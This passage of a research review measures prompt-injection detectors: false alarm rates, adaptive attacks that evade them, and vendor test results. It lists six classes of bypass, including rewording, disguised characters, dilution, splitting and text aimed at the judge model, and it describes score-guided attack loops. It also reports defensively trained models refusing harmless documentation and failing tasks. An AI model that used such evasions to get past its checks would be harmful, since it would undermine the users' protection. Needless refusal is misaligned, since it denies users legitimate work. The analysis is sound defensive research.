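| Deepset's classifier | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge model | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard (a commercial service) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
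| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Li and Liu reduced over-blocking in their own detector, InjecGuard. After training it once, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and trained the detector again from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36 to 13 percent, while its detection rate rose from 76 to 77 percent.

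That improvement may not carry over to real text. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that such training helps mainly with texts of the same kind. InjecGuard still flagged one in seven ordinary harmless texts.

More recent results on NotInject look much better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guard models on it in *Safety Reconstructed*. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing. Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, NemoGuard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged at most 3.5 percent, even of the sentences with three trigger words. Granite Guardian's rate rose from 1.8 percent for one trigger word to 10.6 percent for three.

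These results are compatible with those from PIDS-Bench because the guard models serve a different purpose: they look for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, so the word "ignore" is unlikely to trigger them. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on it. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the NotInject sentences but also missed 72 percent of the attacks. Lek and colleagues did not test whether their guard models catch prompt injections.

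Content-safety models over-block too, but on words associated with harm. Lek and colleagues also tested them on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23 percent of these prompts, and the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 20 percent.

The two tests also use different kinds of harmless text. NotInject consists of sentences that a language model wrote around certain words, while many of the PIDS-Bench prompts are real questions and instructions about AI systems. The smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 24 percent of the public look-alikes in PIDS-Bench, although a larger version flagged almost nothing in NotInject. The difference in model size may explain part of the gap, but a low false positive rate on NotInject doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

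### Judging detectors at very low false positive rates

A classifier normally chooses whichever label has the higher probability, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues argue that this is wrong for prompt injection because attacks are rare. They recommend first deciding what false alarm rate the application can tolerate, then finding the threshold that produces that rate, and then measuring how many attacks the detector catches.

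The PromptShield benchmark combines harmless chats and instruction-following tasks with several kinds of attack. Detectors were trained on 20,000 texts and tested on about 24,000 from other datasets, with different wording in the attacks. The table gives detection rates at three false positive rates.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
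| PromptShield, based on DeBERTa | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The DeBERTa version has a high AUROC of 0.976, but it catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, because the only threshold strict enough to meet that target was 1, at which it flags nothing. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B does much better, but it has more than forty times as many parameters, so running it on every email takes more compute.

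These figures probably overstate how well all the detectors perform, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for testing. They acknowledge this and recommend using separate texts for the two steps. The lowest false positive rates are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.05 percent, 10,000 harmless texts produce five false alarms, so a few unusual texts could change the result considerably.

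A detector with a low false positive rate on one collection of texts may have a high rate on another. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector could catch 98 percent of attacks while flagging 1 percent of the ordinary texts in their main test, but at their best threshold it flagged more than a fifth of the public harmless texts that resemble attacks. A developer who follows Jacob and colleagues' advice therefore needs to choose the threshold using texts that resemble the application's traffic, and to check the false positive rate separately for groups of users whose harmless texts might be flagged much more often than average.

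### Refused users and broken tasks

The first harm of a false alarm is that the application refuses to do something legitimate. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard's first version flagged 2.9 percent of the harmless texts in PromptShield. At that rate, someone who sent 20 harmless messages a day would have about four blocked each week. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would want to deploy such a detector.

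One refusal can make an agent fail a whole task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied this in models trained to refuse or ignore injections, rather than in separate detectors. They gave the models 97 tasks without real attacks, but added attack-like phrases to some of the tool results. Each agent could take up to ten steps. Llama-3-8B completed 87 percent of the tasks before a defensive training method called SecAlign and 64 percent after it. Mistral-7B's completion rate fell from 51 to 1 percent.

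The agent software treated each of the model's refusals as an error and retried until the agent ran out of steps. A detector could cause a similar loop if an agent keeps fetching a blocked page and can't take another route or ask the user. The section on developers' own measurements covers how Claude Code handles retries.

Li and Zhao's numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen with a separate detector, because the models with SecAlign training refused to act on the first step in almost half of the tasks. They hadn't yet received any tool results, so the attack-like phrases can't have caused those refusals. SecAlign training also doesn't always cause this damage. Llama-3.1-8B completed 86 percent of the tasks with a version of SecAlign from Meta.

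In a separate test, Li and Zhao gave models 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "bypass" and "override". The original Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B refused none of them. After defensive training with SecAlign or StruQ, the models refused between 25 and 71 percent. The sample is small, but coding agents often read this sort of text.

### Ignored alerts and looser thresholds

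A company can avoid refusing legitimate requests by sending flagged text to human reviewers instead of blocking it. But if almost every flag is false, the reviewers may stop reading carefully, as the studies of industrial operators that Axelsson cited would suggest.

DeBERTa gave almost a third of the harmless texts that resemble attacks in PIDS-Bench a score of at least 0.9. Reviewers who started with the highest scores to save time would therefore find discussions of security among the real attacks. An application that blocks high-scoring text automatically and asks the user only about doubtful cases would block such discussions without asking.

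A developer who gets complaints about false alarms may also loosen the detector, which lets more attacks through. Jacob and colleagues measured this trade-off for the first Prompt Guard.

| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| 0.99988 | 1.0% | 12.8% |

Moving from the first threshold to the last removes almost two thirds of the false alarms but also almost half of the detections. At the last threshold, the detector still flags one harmless text in a hundred. Meta had reported a detection rate of 71 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate on its own tests, so a developer who relied on that figure would have expected a much higher detection rate at this threshold.

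A more targeted option is to use a looser threshold only for texts that often cause false alarms, such as those in JSON. Shire and Kim suggest testing this, but warn that an attacker who controls the format could exploit it. The attacker would simply put the injection in JSON. Exempting a trusted user is safer than exempting a format, if the exemption covers only what the user types and not the emails or web pages the assistant reads for the user.

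### People who write about security

False alarms most affect people whose work uses the vocabulary of attacks. Shire and Kim mention developer support tools, company search assistants and chatbots that teach security. An overall false positive rate can hide the effect on these users.

In PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa flagged 31.4 percent of harmless messages about security and 1.2 percent of other harmless messages. At those rates, if 1 percent of an application's harmless traffic is about security, the overall false positive rate is 1.5 percent, barely above the 1.2 percent without those messages. The detector would still flag almost a third of such messages from the security team. In a support tool for developers where 20 percent of harmless traffic is about security, the overall rate would be 7.2 percent.

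This calculation is only an illustration. Shire and Kim warn that their look-alikes are a stress test, meant to reveal over-blocking, not to predict how often it happens in deployment. Real users might ask easier security questions than those in the benchmark, and a company would have to find out how much of its traffic concerns security.

### False alarms in deployed products

False alarms also occur in commercial products. The security company CrowdStrike sells a detector for malicious prompts as part of its AIDR product. In a March 2026 release note, Lapine announced that CrowdStrike had reduced false positives on harmless prompts, including those containing common keywords such as "ignore". The same update improved detection of attacks that use emojis, invisible characters or other disguises. CrowdStrike gave no error rates from before or after the change, so it is unclear how common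 the false alarms were.

None of the false positive rates in this section were measured on traffic from a deployed application. The closest substitute is a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the two studies that used it tested only part of it. Shire and Kim selected prompts by topic, and Jacob and colleagues removed toxic content and kept only the first message of each conversation. The counts from Perplexity's browser agent, described in the previous section, suggest what share of its flags were correct, but calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of harmless pages that the detector let through.

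Vendors could publish an estimate of a detector's false positive rate without labelling any traffic. When attacks are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, so the share of all traffic that a detector flags is close to its false positive rate. For example, if a detector flags 0.4 percent of messages, and at most one message in 1,000 is an attack, its false positive rate must be between about 0.3 and 0.4 percent. A developer can make the same estimate by running a detector in log-only mode before letting it block anything.

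## Tests against attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures a detector's average performance on attacks written before the test began. An attacker needs only one text that scores below the detector's threshold and gets the model to do what they want, and they can keep changing the text until they find one.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word the hidden paragraph in the invoice, and a detector catches 9,900 of them. A test on a random sample would show a detection rate of about 99 percent. An attacker who tries wordings at random, and learns whether each was flagged, will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that passes. If the attacker can also see the detector's score, the search is usually quicker, because a wording that scores 0.7 is a better starting point than one that scores 0.99. Once a wording passes, the attacker can send only that one, so the detection rate on the attack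 emails users receive is zero.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that years ago attackers regularly broke published defences for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks. They criticise most papers on prompt injection and jailbreaking for still testing defences with old collections of attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

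### Success rates against single detectors

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Three of the defences add to or rearrange the model's prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, and six are detectors. Four of the detectors classify text: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard (a later version of Li and Liu's InjecGuard). The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a language model on the suspicious text and check how the model behaves. Adaptive attacks reached success rates of 95 percent or more against the six defences that aren't detectors, though the rates were lower for the prompt-based defences when the model was GPT-5 Mini.

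To test the four text classifiers and MELON, the researchers used 80 AgentDojo tasks covering office work, chat and travel bookings. An attacking language model wrote new versions of each injection, and a second model graded them from 1 to 10. The attacking model received these grades, the agent's output, and the detector's score and verdict, and could query the system up to 800 times per task. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it failed at the user's task.

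The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent run on each of two models. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
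| Protect AI's classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a test with only fixed attacks would have given both a perfect score. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even without a detector, so any detector would have looked perfect.

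Each detector's effect is the difference between its row and the top row. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Protect AI's classifier reduced ordinary task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either ordinary tasks or attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small gains would remain if developers tuned the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate.

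Differences of a few points mean little with 80 tasks. The figures for Protect AI's classifier also come from a smaller set, because it wrongly flagged some of the data the attacker was supposed to steal as an attack and removed it. That may be why attacks on GPT-5 Mini appear to succeed more often with this classifier than without it.

The detectors did make attackers work harder. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a detector and between 20 and 46 with one. These medians leave out tasks on which the attacker never succeeded.

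Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. The participants beat every challenge. The automated attacker and the participants both tried 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The automated attacker succeeded on 69 percent of these, the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 percent, and the participants as a group succeeded on all of them. The group result benefits from pooling many people's attempts, but a deployed product also faces many people.

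The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the detectors. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share was 24 percent with Prompt Guard 2 and 9 percent without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. A likelier explanation is that the contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it.

An earlier study gave attackers even more information. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, assumed complete access to the agent's model, the defence and all the prompts. With that access, a program can calculate which changes to a text make the agent more likely to obey and the detector more likely to call the text harmless. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases, and adaptive attacks succeeded more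 than half the time against every one. Three of the defences were detectors:

- A classifier from Protect AI caught 61 percent of the original attacks. After adaptation, it caught 1 percent of attacks on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 10 percent on one built on Llama 3 8B.
- A judge model caught 34 percent of the original attacks when it ran on Vicuna-7B and 72 percent when it ran on Llama 3 8B. Its detection rate fell to about zero after adaptation.
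- A perplexity filter caught 65 percent of attacks containing machine-generated strings that ignored the filter, but only 1 percent once the program also had to produce natural-looking text.

The adapted text also made the model more likely to follow the injected instructions. Without any defence, the original attacks worked on the Llama agent only 9 percent of the time, so a success rate above 50 percent can't be due to evading the detector alone. Both models are small and old, and Zhan and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Their results show that detectors of these kinds can fail almost completely against someone with full access, but they don't reliably indicate how often an attack would succeed on a current product.

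Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a similar fall for an open-source detector he wrote, which compares incoming text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker took its design into account, and none of 20 afterwards. The test is tiny, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of his own detector.

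### Detectors that run a model on the text

Data Sentinel and MELON are designed to rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results, not the user.

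The idea is attractive because neither check depends on what an attack typically looks like, but Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker evaded Data Sentinel in every case and got the main model to perform a different task with over 80 percent accuracy. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowing how the defence worked, and 95 percent with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped only somewhat.

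### Several detectors at once

If one detector misses a text, another might catch it. The mail assistant contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew they had to defeat a combination of detectors. At the easier levels, the user asked for a summary of two or ten emails, one of which was the attacker's. At the harder levels, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker first had to write an email that the assistant's search would find. At the hardest level, the attacker also had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email.

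The organisers tested four defences, first separately and then together: spotlighting, which only marks outside text; Microsoft's Prompt Shields; a judge model; and TaskTracker, an activation probe that compares the model's internal state before and after it processes the emails. The main phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four levels, two models and five defence settings. Over both phases, the 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts.

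Combining the defences significantly reduced the attackers' success, since an email had to get past every detector and still work on the model despite the spotlighting. The judge model was the strongest single detector, catching 99.4 percent of attacks, compared with 60 to 68 percent for text classifiers. If any flag blocks an email, a combination that includes the judge catches at least as many attacks as the judge alone, but it also raises every member's false alarms.

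Attackers needed only five to six times as many attempts against the judge as against the text classifiers, even though the judge's miss rate was more than 50 times lower. The two comparisons may not cover the same emails, but the mismatch is probably partly because participants learned from their failures. A detector's miss rate on all submissions includes many poor early attempts, and the attacker needs only the last one to work.

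The organisers then strengthened the defences for a second phase by updating the classifier, refining the judge's prompt, and blocking emails from the main phase and paraphrases of them. Participants had fewer successes, but some of their new attacks still worked. Blocking old attacks had limited effect because the texts were varied. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the 208,000 texts into 500 groups by vocabulary, even the largest groups contained only about 3,000.

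Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several detectors and that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. But their published success rates are for single defences, so it is unclear how much harder the combinations were to defeat. Zhan and colleagues also tested defences singly, and suggest that combining all three of their detectors could improve detection. In their experiments, a text tuned against one defence usually worked less well against the others.

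Munirathinam found the same pattern in another small test. His full set of detectors caught all 20 texts that had evaded one of them, and it caught 14 even without its trained classifier. However, the attacker had aimed at only one detector. Someone who knew about the full set could have adjusted the texts to evade all of them, as participants in the mail contest had to. The contest is therefore better evidence about combinations, and it supports the conclusion that they make attacks harder but not impossible.

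### Six classes of bypass

Most attackers in these tests didn't need a new idea. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in their automated attacks that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. The known ways of evading a detector fall into six general classes:

- **Rewording:** the text asks for the same action without the phrases that the detector associates with attacks.
- **Disguised characters:** the text looks unfamiliar to the detector, but the main model can still interpret it.
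- **Other languages:** the text is in a language on which the detector had little or no training.
- **Dilution:** a large amount of harmless content surrounds the injected text.
- **Splitting:** several messages or documents each contain a part that looks harmless by itself.
- **Text aimed at the judge:** the text tries to influence the model that acts as the detector.

Developers can partly counter some of these evasions by normalising characters, training on more languages or checking several messages together. Rewording is harder to counter because a reworded attack may look just like ordinary business mail. Munirathinam's pattern rules caught about 92 percent of explicit commands to override earlier instructions in three collections of attacks, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler indirect injections. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests contained no obvious sign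 of harm, and the researchers argue that the detectors couldn't have flagged them without many more false alarms.

The best measurements of dilution come from tests on web agents. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies how an agent carries out a task, places an injection where the agent will probably see it, and revises the attack if it fails. In ten runs on each of three web applications, its injections succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for fixed templates from an earlier benchmark. The agents had no separate detector.

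Syros and colleagues then tested nine detectors on the injected texts, both alone (79 texts) and within browser observations (817 observations), and on 109 clean observations. A browser observation is what the agent's software sends to the model to describe the page and the agent's current state. The table shows seven of the nine detectors.

| Detector | Injected text alone: caught | Whole observation: caught | Clean observation: flagged |
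|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.5% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 31.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Protect AI's classifier (version 2) | 55.7% | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Data Sentinel | 1.3% | 32.2% | 5.5% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.3% | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The three Llama Guard models did much worse on whole observations than on the injected text alone. An application that can separate user comments from the rest of a page might get better results by checking each comment on its own. This wouldn't help every detector, because Data Sentinel and the first Prompt Guard caught more attacks in whole observations. Protect AI's classifier flagged nearly everything, and clean observations slightly more often than attacked ones, so its flags were useless. Its first version flagged nothing, and the original Llama Guard caught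 only 2 percent of attacked observations.

Syros and colleagues' system had tuned its attacks to the agents with no detector running. The low detection rates therefore don't come from deliberate evasion, and an attacker who also took the detectors into account could probably lower them further. The 817 observations are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made them by inserting different injections into 31 originals. With only 109 clean observations, a measured false positive rate of zero is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.7 percent.

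### Attackers' access and budgets

A developer could reasonably object that few real attackers have such favourable conditions. Someone who emails a stranger an invoice with hidden instructions usually gets no reply, let alone a detector's score. Hundreds of failed attempts might also alert the company. The tests differ a good deal in how much they let attackers do.

| Test | What attackers could see | What they couldn't see |
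|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The internals of the agent's model and the detector, and all prompts | Nothing relevant |
| Nasr and colleagues, automated | The detector's score and verdict, and the agent's output | The internals of the agent's model |
| Nasr and colleagues, contest | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | The model's name, and whether a defence was running |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | How the defences worked, and which stages each email had passed | The model's output, the system prompt and the names of the tools |
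| Syros and colleagues | The traffic between a local copy of the agent and its model | The detectors' verdicts |

Nasr and colleagues defend their large budget by saying they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. A defence can still rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. They leave open how few resources an equally strong attack would need.

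Their own results suggest that the 800-query budget mattered less than the objection implies. The automated attacker rarely used all 800 queries, and its success usually levelled off after 100 to 200. In Chen and colleagues' similar test on a browser agent, the attacker succeeded on 84 percent of tasks within 64 attempts, despite a detector.

It is often also realistic to assume that an attacker has access to the detector, since Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard are as easy to download and practise on as Prompt Guard 2. Model Armor can't be downloaded, but an attacker could presumably become a customer. Attackers can realistically get access to many agents too. Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker first studies a local copy of the agent and then posts the finished text from an ordinary user account, so the target is exposed only to the finished text.

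Practicing on a copy helps an attacker only if the attack also works on the real target, and there is some evidence that it often does. Participants in the mail contest wrote their attacks for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on other models, the attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini, and 32 percent on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. They also succeeded 37 percent of the time on a simplified coding agent. These replays tested models, not detectors, but a text classifier is even easier to copy because a downloaded version with the same settings gives the same score as the one in the product.

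The objection is strongest for things that exist only inside a particular deployment. Munirathinam assumes that attackers have a detector's code, thresholds and published test results, but not its record of what each sender has tried before. One of his techniques used that record to block a text that would normally have passed, because ten earlier texts from the same source had scored just below the threshold. This could stop someone who practises on the live system, but it would do less against someone who practises elsewhere and then sends a single email, or who uses a new address each time.

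Zhan and colleagues' attacker is therefore realistic mainly where both the agent's model and the detector are open. Attackers who see only the detector's scores or verdicts are fairly realistic for many more products, if they can get a copy of the detector or an account with its supplier. A company that trains its own detector and keeps it private would remove the easiest way to practise, but the detector might still do worse against real attackers than on a fixed test.

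### How often real attackers make the effort

These success rates apply once someone has decided to adapt an attack to a particular defence. The tests don't measure how many attackers would do so, since both contests offered prizes and researchers ran the automated attacks.

Let q be the share of attacks that come from people who adapt, a the success rate of adapted attacks, and f the success rate of ordinary ones. The overall success rate is then

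q·a + (1 − q)·f

Nasr and colleagues tested PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that no unadapted attacks succeeded, while 71 percent of adapted ones did. If 1 percent of attacks were adapted, 0.7 percent of all attacks would succeed. If 20 percent were adapted, 14 percent would succeed. A detector that fails almost every adaptive test can therefore still stop most of the attacks a product receives, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. EchoLeak, a flaw covered in a later section, proves that an email attack on a deployed assistant is possible, but a single case can't show what share of attacks are adapted.

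The value of q probably also depends on the target. Few people would spend a day tuning an email to get a discount from a shopping chatbot, but an attacker might spend weeks on an assistant with access to a law firm's files. The adaptive success rate is the more relevant figure for the law firm, even if most of the attacks it receives are crude copies.

A good result in an adaptive test shows only that the attackers in that test failed. People and the automated attacker both tried 29 of the combinations. A developer who had used only the automated attacker would have counted nearly a third of these as safe, but people broke all of those.

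## Developers' measurements of their own products

A company that sells an agent can run the same attacks with its detectors on and with them off. The difference in attack success rates shows what detection adds to the model's own resistance. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because the detectors run on the company's servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such comparisons for agents that browse the web, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. Most of them are in system cards, the documents about testing that it releases with new models.

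### Browser agents with and without detectors

In November 2025, Anthropic published prompt injection test results for its Chrome extension, which lets Claude read pages, fill in forms and click buttons in the user's browser. Classifiers scan all the untrusted content that reaches the model, and the extension adjusts the model's behaviour when they flag something. An automated attacker tried and combined many known injection techniques, making 100 attempts at each environment. Without detectors, 8.0 percent of the injections that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6 percent with the detectors from the extension's first release and 1.4 percent with a new set.

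The old detectors did almost nothing for this model. The 0.4-point difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The old detectors helped two older models a little more, lowering the rate of successful attacks from 13.8 percent to about 11 percent. For each of the four models tested, the new detectors stopped between 80 and 86 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

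These percentages aren't detection rates, because a flag in this product doesn't block the text. Let s be the attack success rate without detectors, d the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detectors flag, and r the chance that the model obeys the injection despite the flag. The success rate with detectors is then

s · (1 − d + d·r)

and the share of successful attacks that the detectors prevent is d(1 − r). For Opus 4.5, that share was about 83 percent. The detectors might have flagged 83 percent of the attacks, with the model resisting every flagged one, or they might have flagged all of them, with the model obeying 17 percent anyway. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the response to a flag, and the published figures don't separate the two.

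For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested prompt injections in 389 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without detectors, 0.49 percent of injections succeeded against Opus 4.6 in its standard mode, compared with 5.06 percent against Opus 4.5, which left far fewer for the detectors to stop.

Anthropic also compared the detectors it had released with Opus 4.5 to an updated set. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one scenario with the earlier set and in three with the updated set. Attacks on two other models also succeeded in two more scenarios each with the updated set. But the updated set had a false positive rate 15 times lower on production traffic, and it ran faster. Few developers publish anything about false alarms in a deployed product, but Anthropic gave only a ratio, which could mean a fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent or from 0.15 percent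 to 0.01 percent.

By May 2026, attacks in the old browser test almost never succeeded, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new ones in more complex web environments. The attackers targeted Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried their attacks on other models, making ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models wrote out their reasoning before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking.

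| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 53% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 59% |

The benefit of detection depends on the model it protects. Anthropic's detectors include activation probes, which may work better on some models than on others. Some models may also respond more strongly to a warning. If a company had switched its agent from Opus 4.8 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and kept the safeguards on, the rate of successful attacks would have risen from one in 200 attempts to almost one in four.

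The rates without safeguards are far higher than in February because the attacks are stronger. Readers can compare models and settings within a system card, but they can compare results from different cards only if the test stayed the same.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same 129 browser scenarios. It compares the bare model with auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. Without safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. The Decoder noted that the zero rate applies only with auto mode on. Claude Cowork, the application in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses at least the probes, so the 3.7 percent rate doesn't describe a product.

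The results for Opus 4.8 give some idea of what the check on actions contributed. With thinking enabled, about six of 1,290 attack attempts against the model succeeded despite the safeguards in May, and only one did with auto mode in July. Without thinking, the number rose from zero to one. The probes had already stopped so many of these attacks that the test can hardly measure further improvement.

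### Coding and computer use

Anthropic tests coding agents and agents that operate a computer's graphical interface with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, training by trial and error, and ideas from human attackers, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. All results are for models with thinking enabled.

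| Model and task | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

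In coding, the detectors stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against both models. In computer use, they stopped between 28 and 54 percent, much less than in the browser tests. Against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, about one coding attack in 50 worked, but attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once in more than a third of the scenarios.

Anthropic attributes the whole increase from 50.0 to 57.1 percent to one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, in which Shade succeeded once in 200 attempts with the safeguards and never without them. The change isn't statistically significant by Anthropic's analysis and doesn't mean that the safeguards made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable. Shade could still break all seven scenarios that it broke without the safeguards, so the detectors made no measurable difference against an attacker who can try 200 times.

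In computer use, about 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, all in the same scenario. The probes reduced this to seven successes, but the scenario was still vulnerable. For Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 5, the probes only reduced the attack success rate in coding from 0.45 to 0.41 percent. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, though that may be chance.

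Anthropic considers these tests favourable to the attacker, because Shade can optimise its attacks on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and each failed attempt might expose them. But the tests may be easy for the detectors to pass. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker against earlier Claude models before Anthropic used it on newer ones, and Anthropic describes no training against the probes. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attackers who received a detector's scores got past most detectors, so an attacker who could practise against Anthropic's probes might well do better than Shade.

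An agent that is good at spotting attacks may also refuse legitimate work. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test, but Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the better balance between robustness and false positives. A buyer can't check that judgement without the false positive rates.

### One attempt and fifteen

The Opus 5 card also includes a test of indirect prompt injection that builds on a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described the contest. Their team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For the new test, participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic reports results on 1,130 of the attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

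Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, so the results measure the models' resistance and are no evidence about the detectors. They do show how risk grows over repeated attempts. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 3.0 percent

The measured figure was 2.0 percent. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15 percent per attempt would give 2.2 percent. Other models had the same kind of gap, and it was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

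| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, if independent | Fifteen attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
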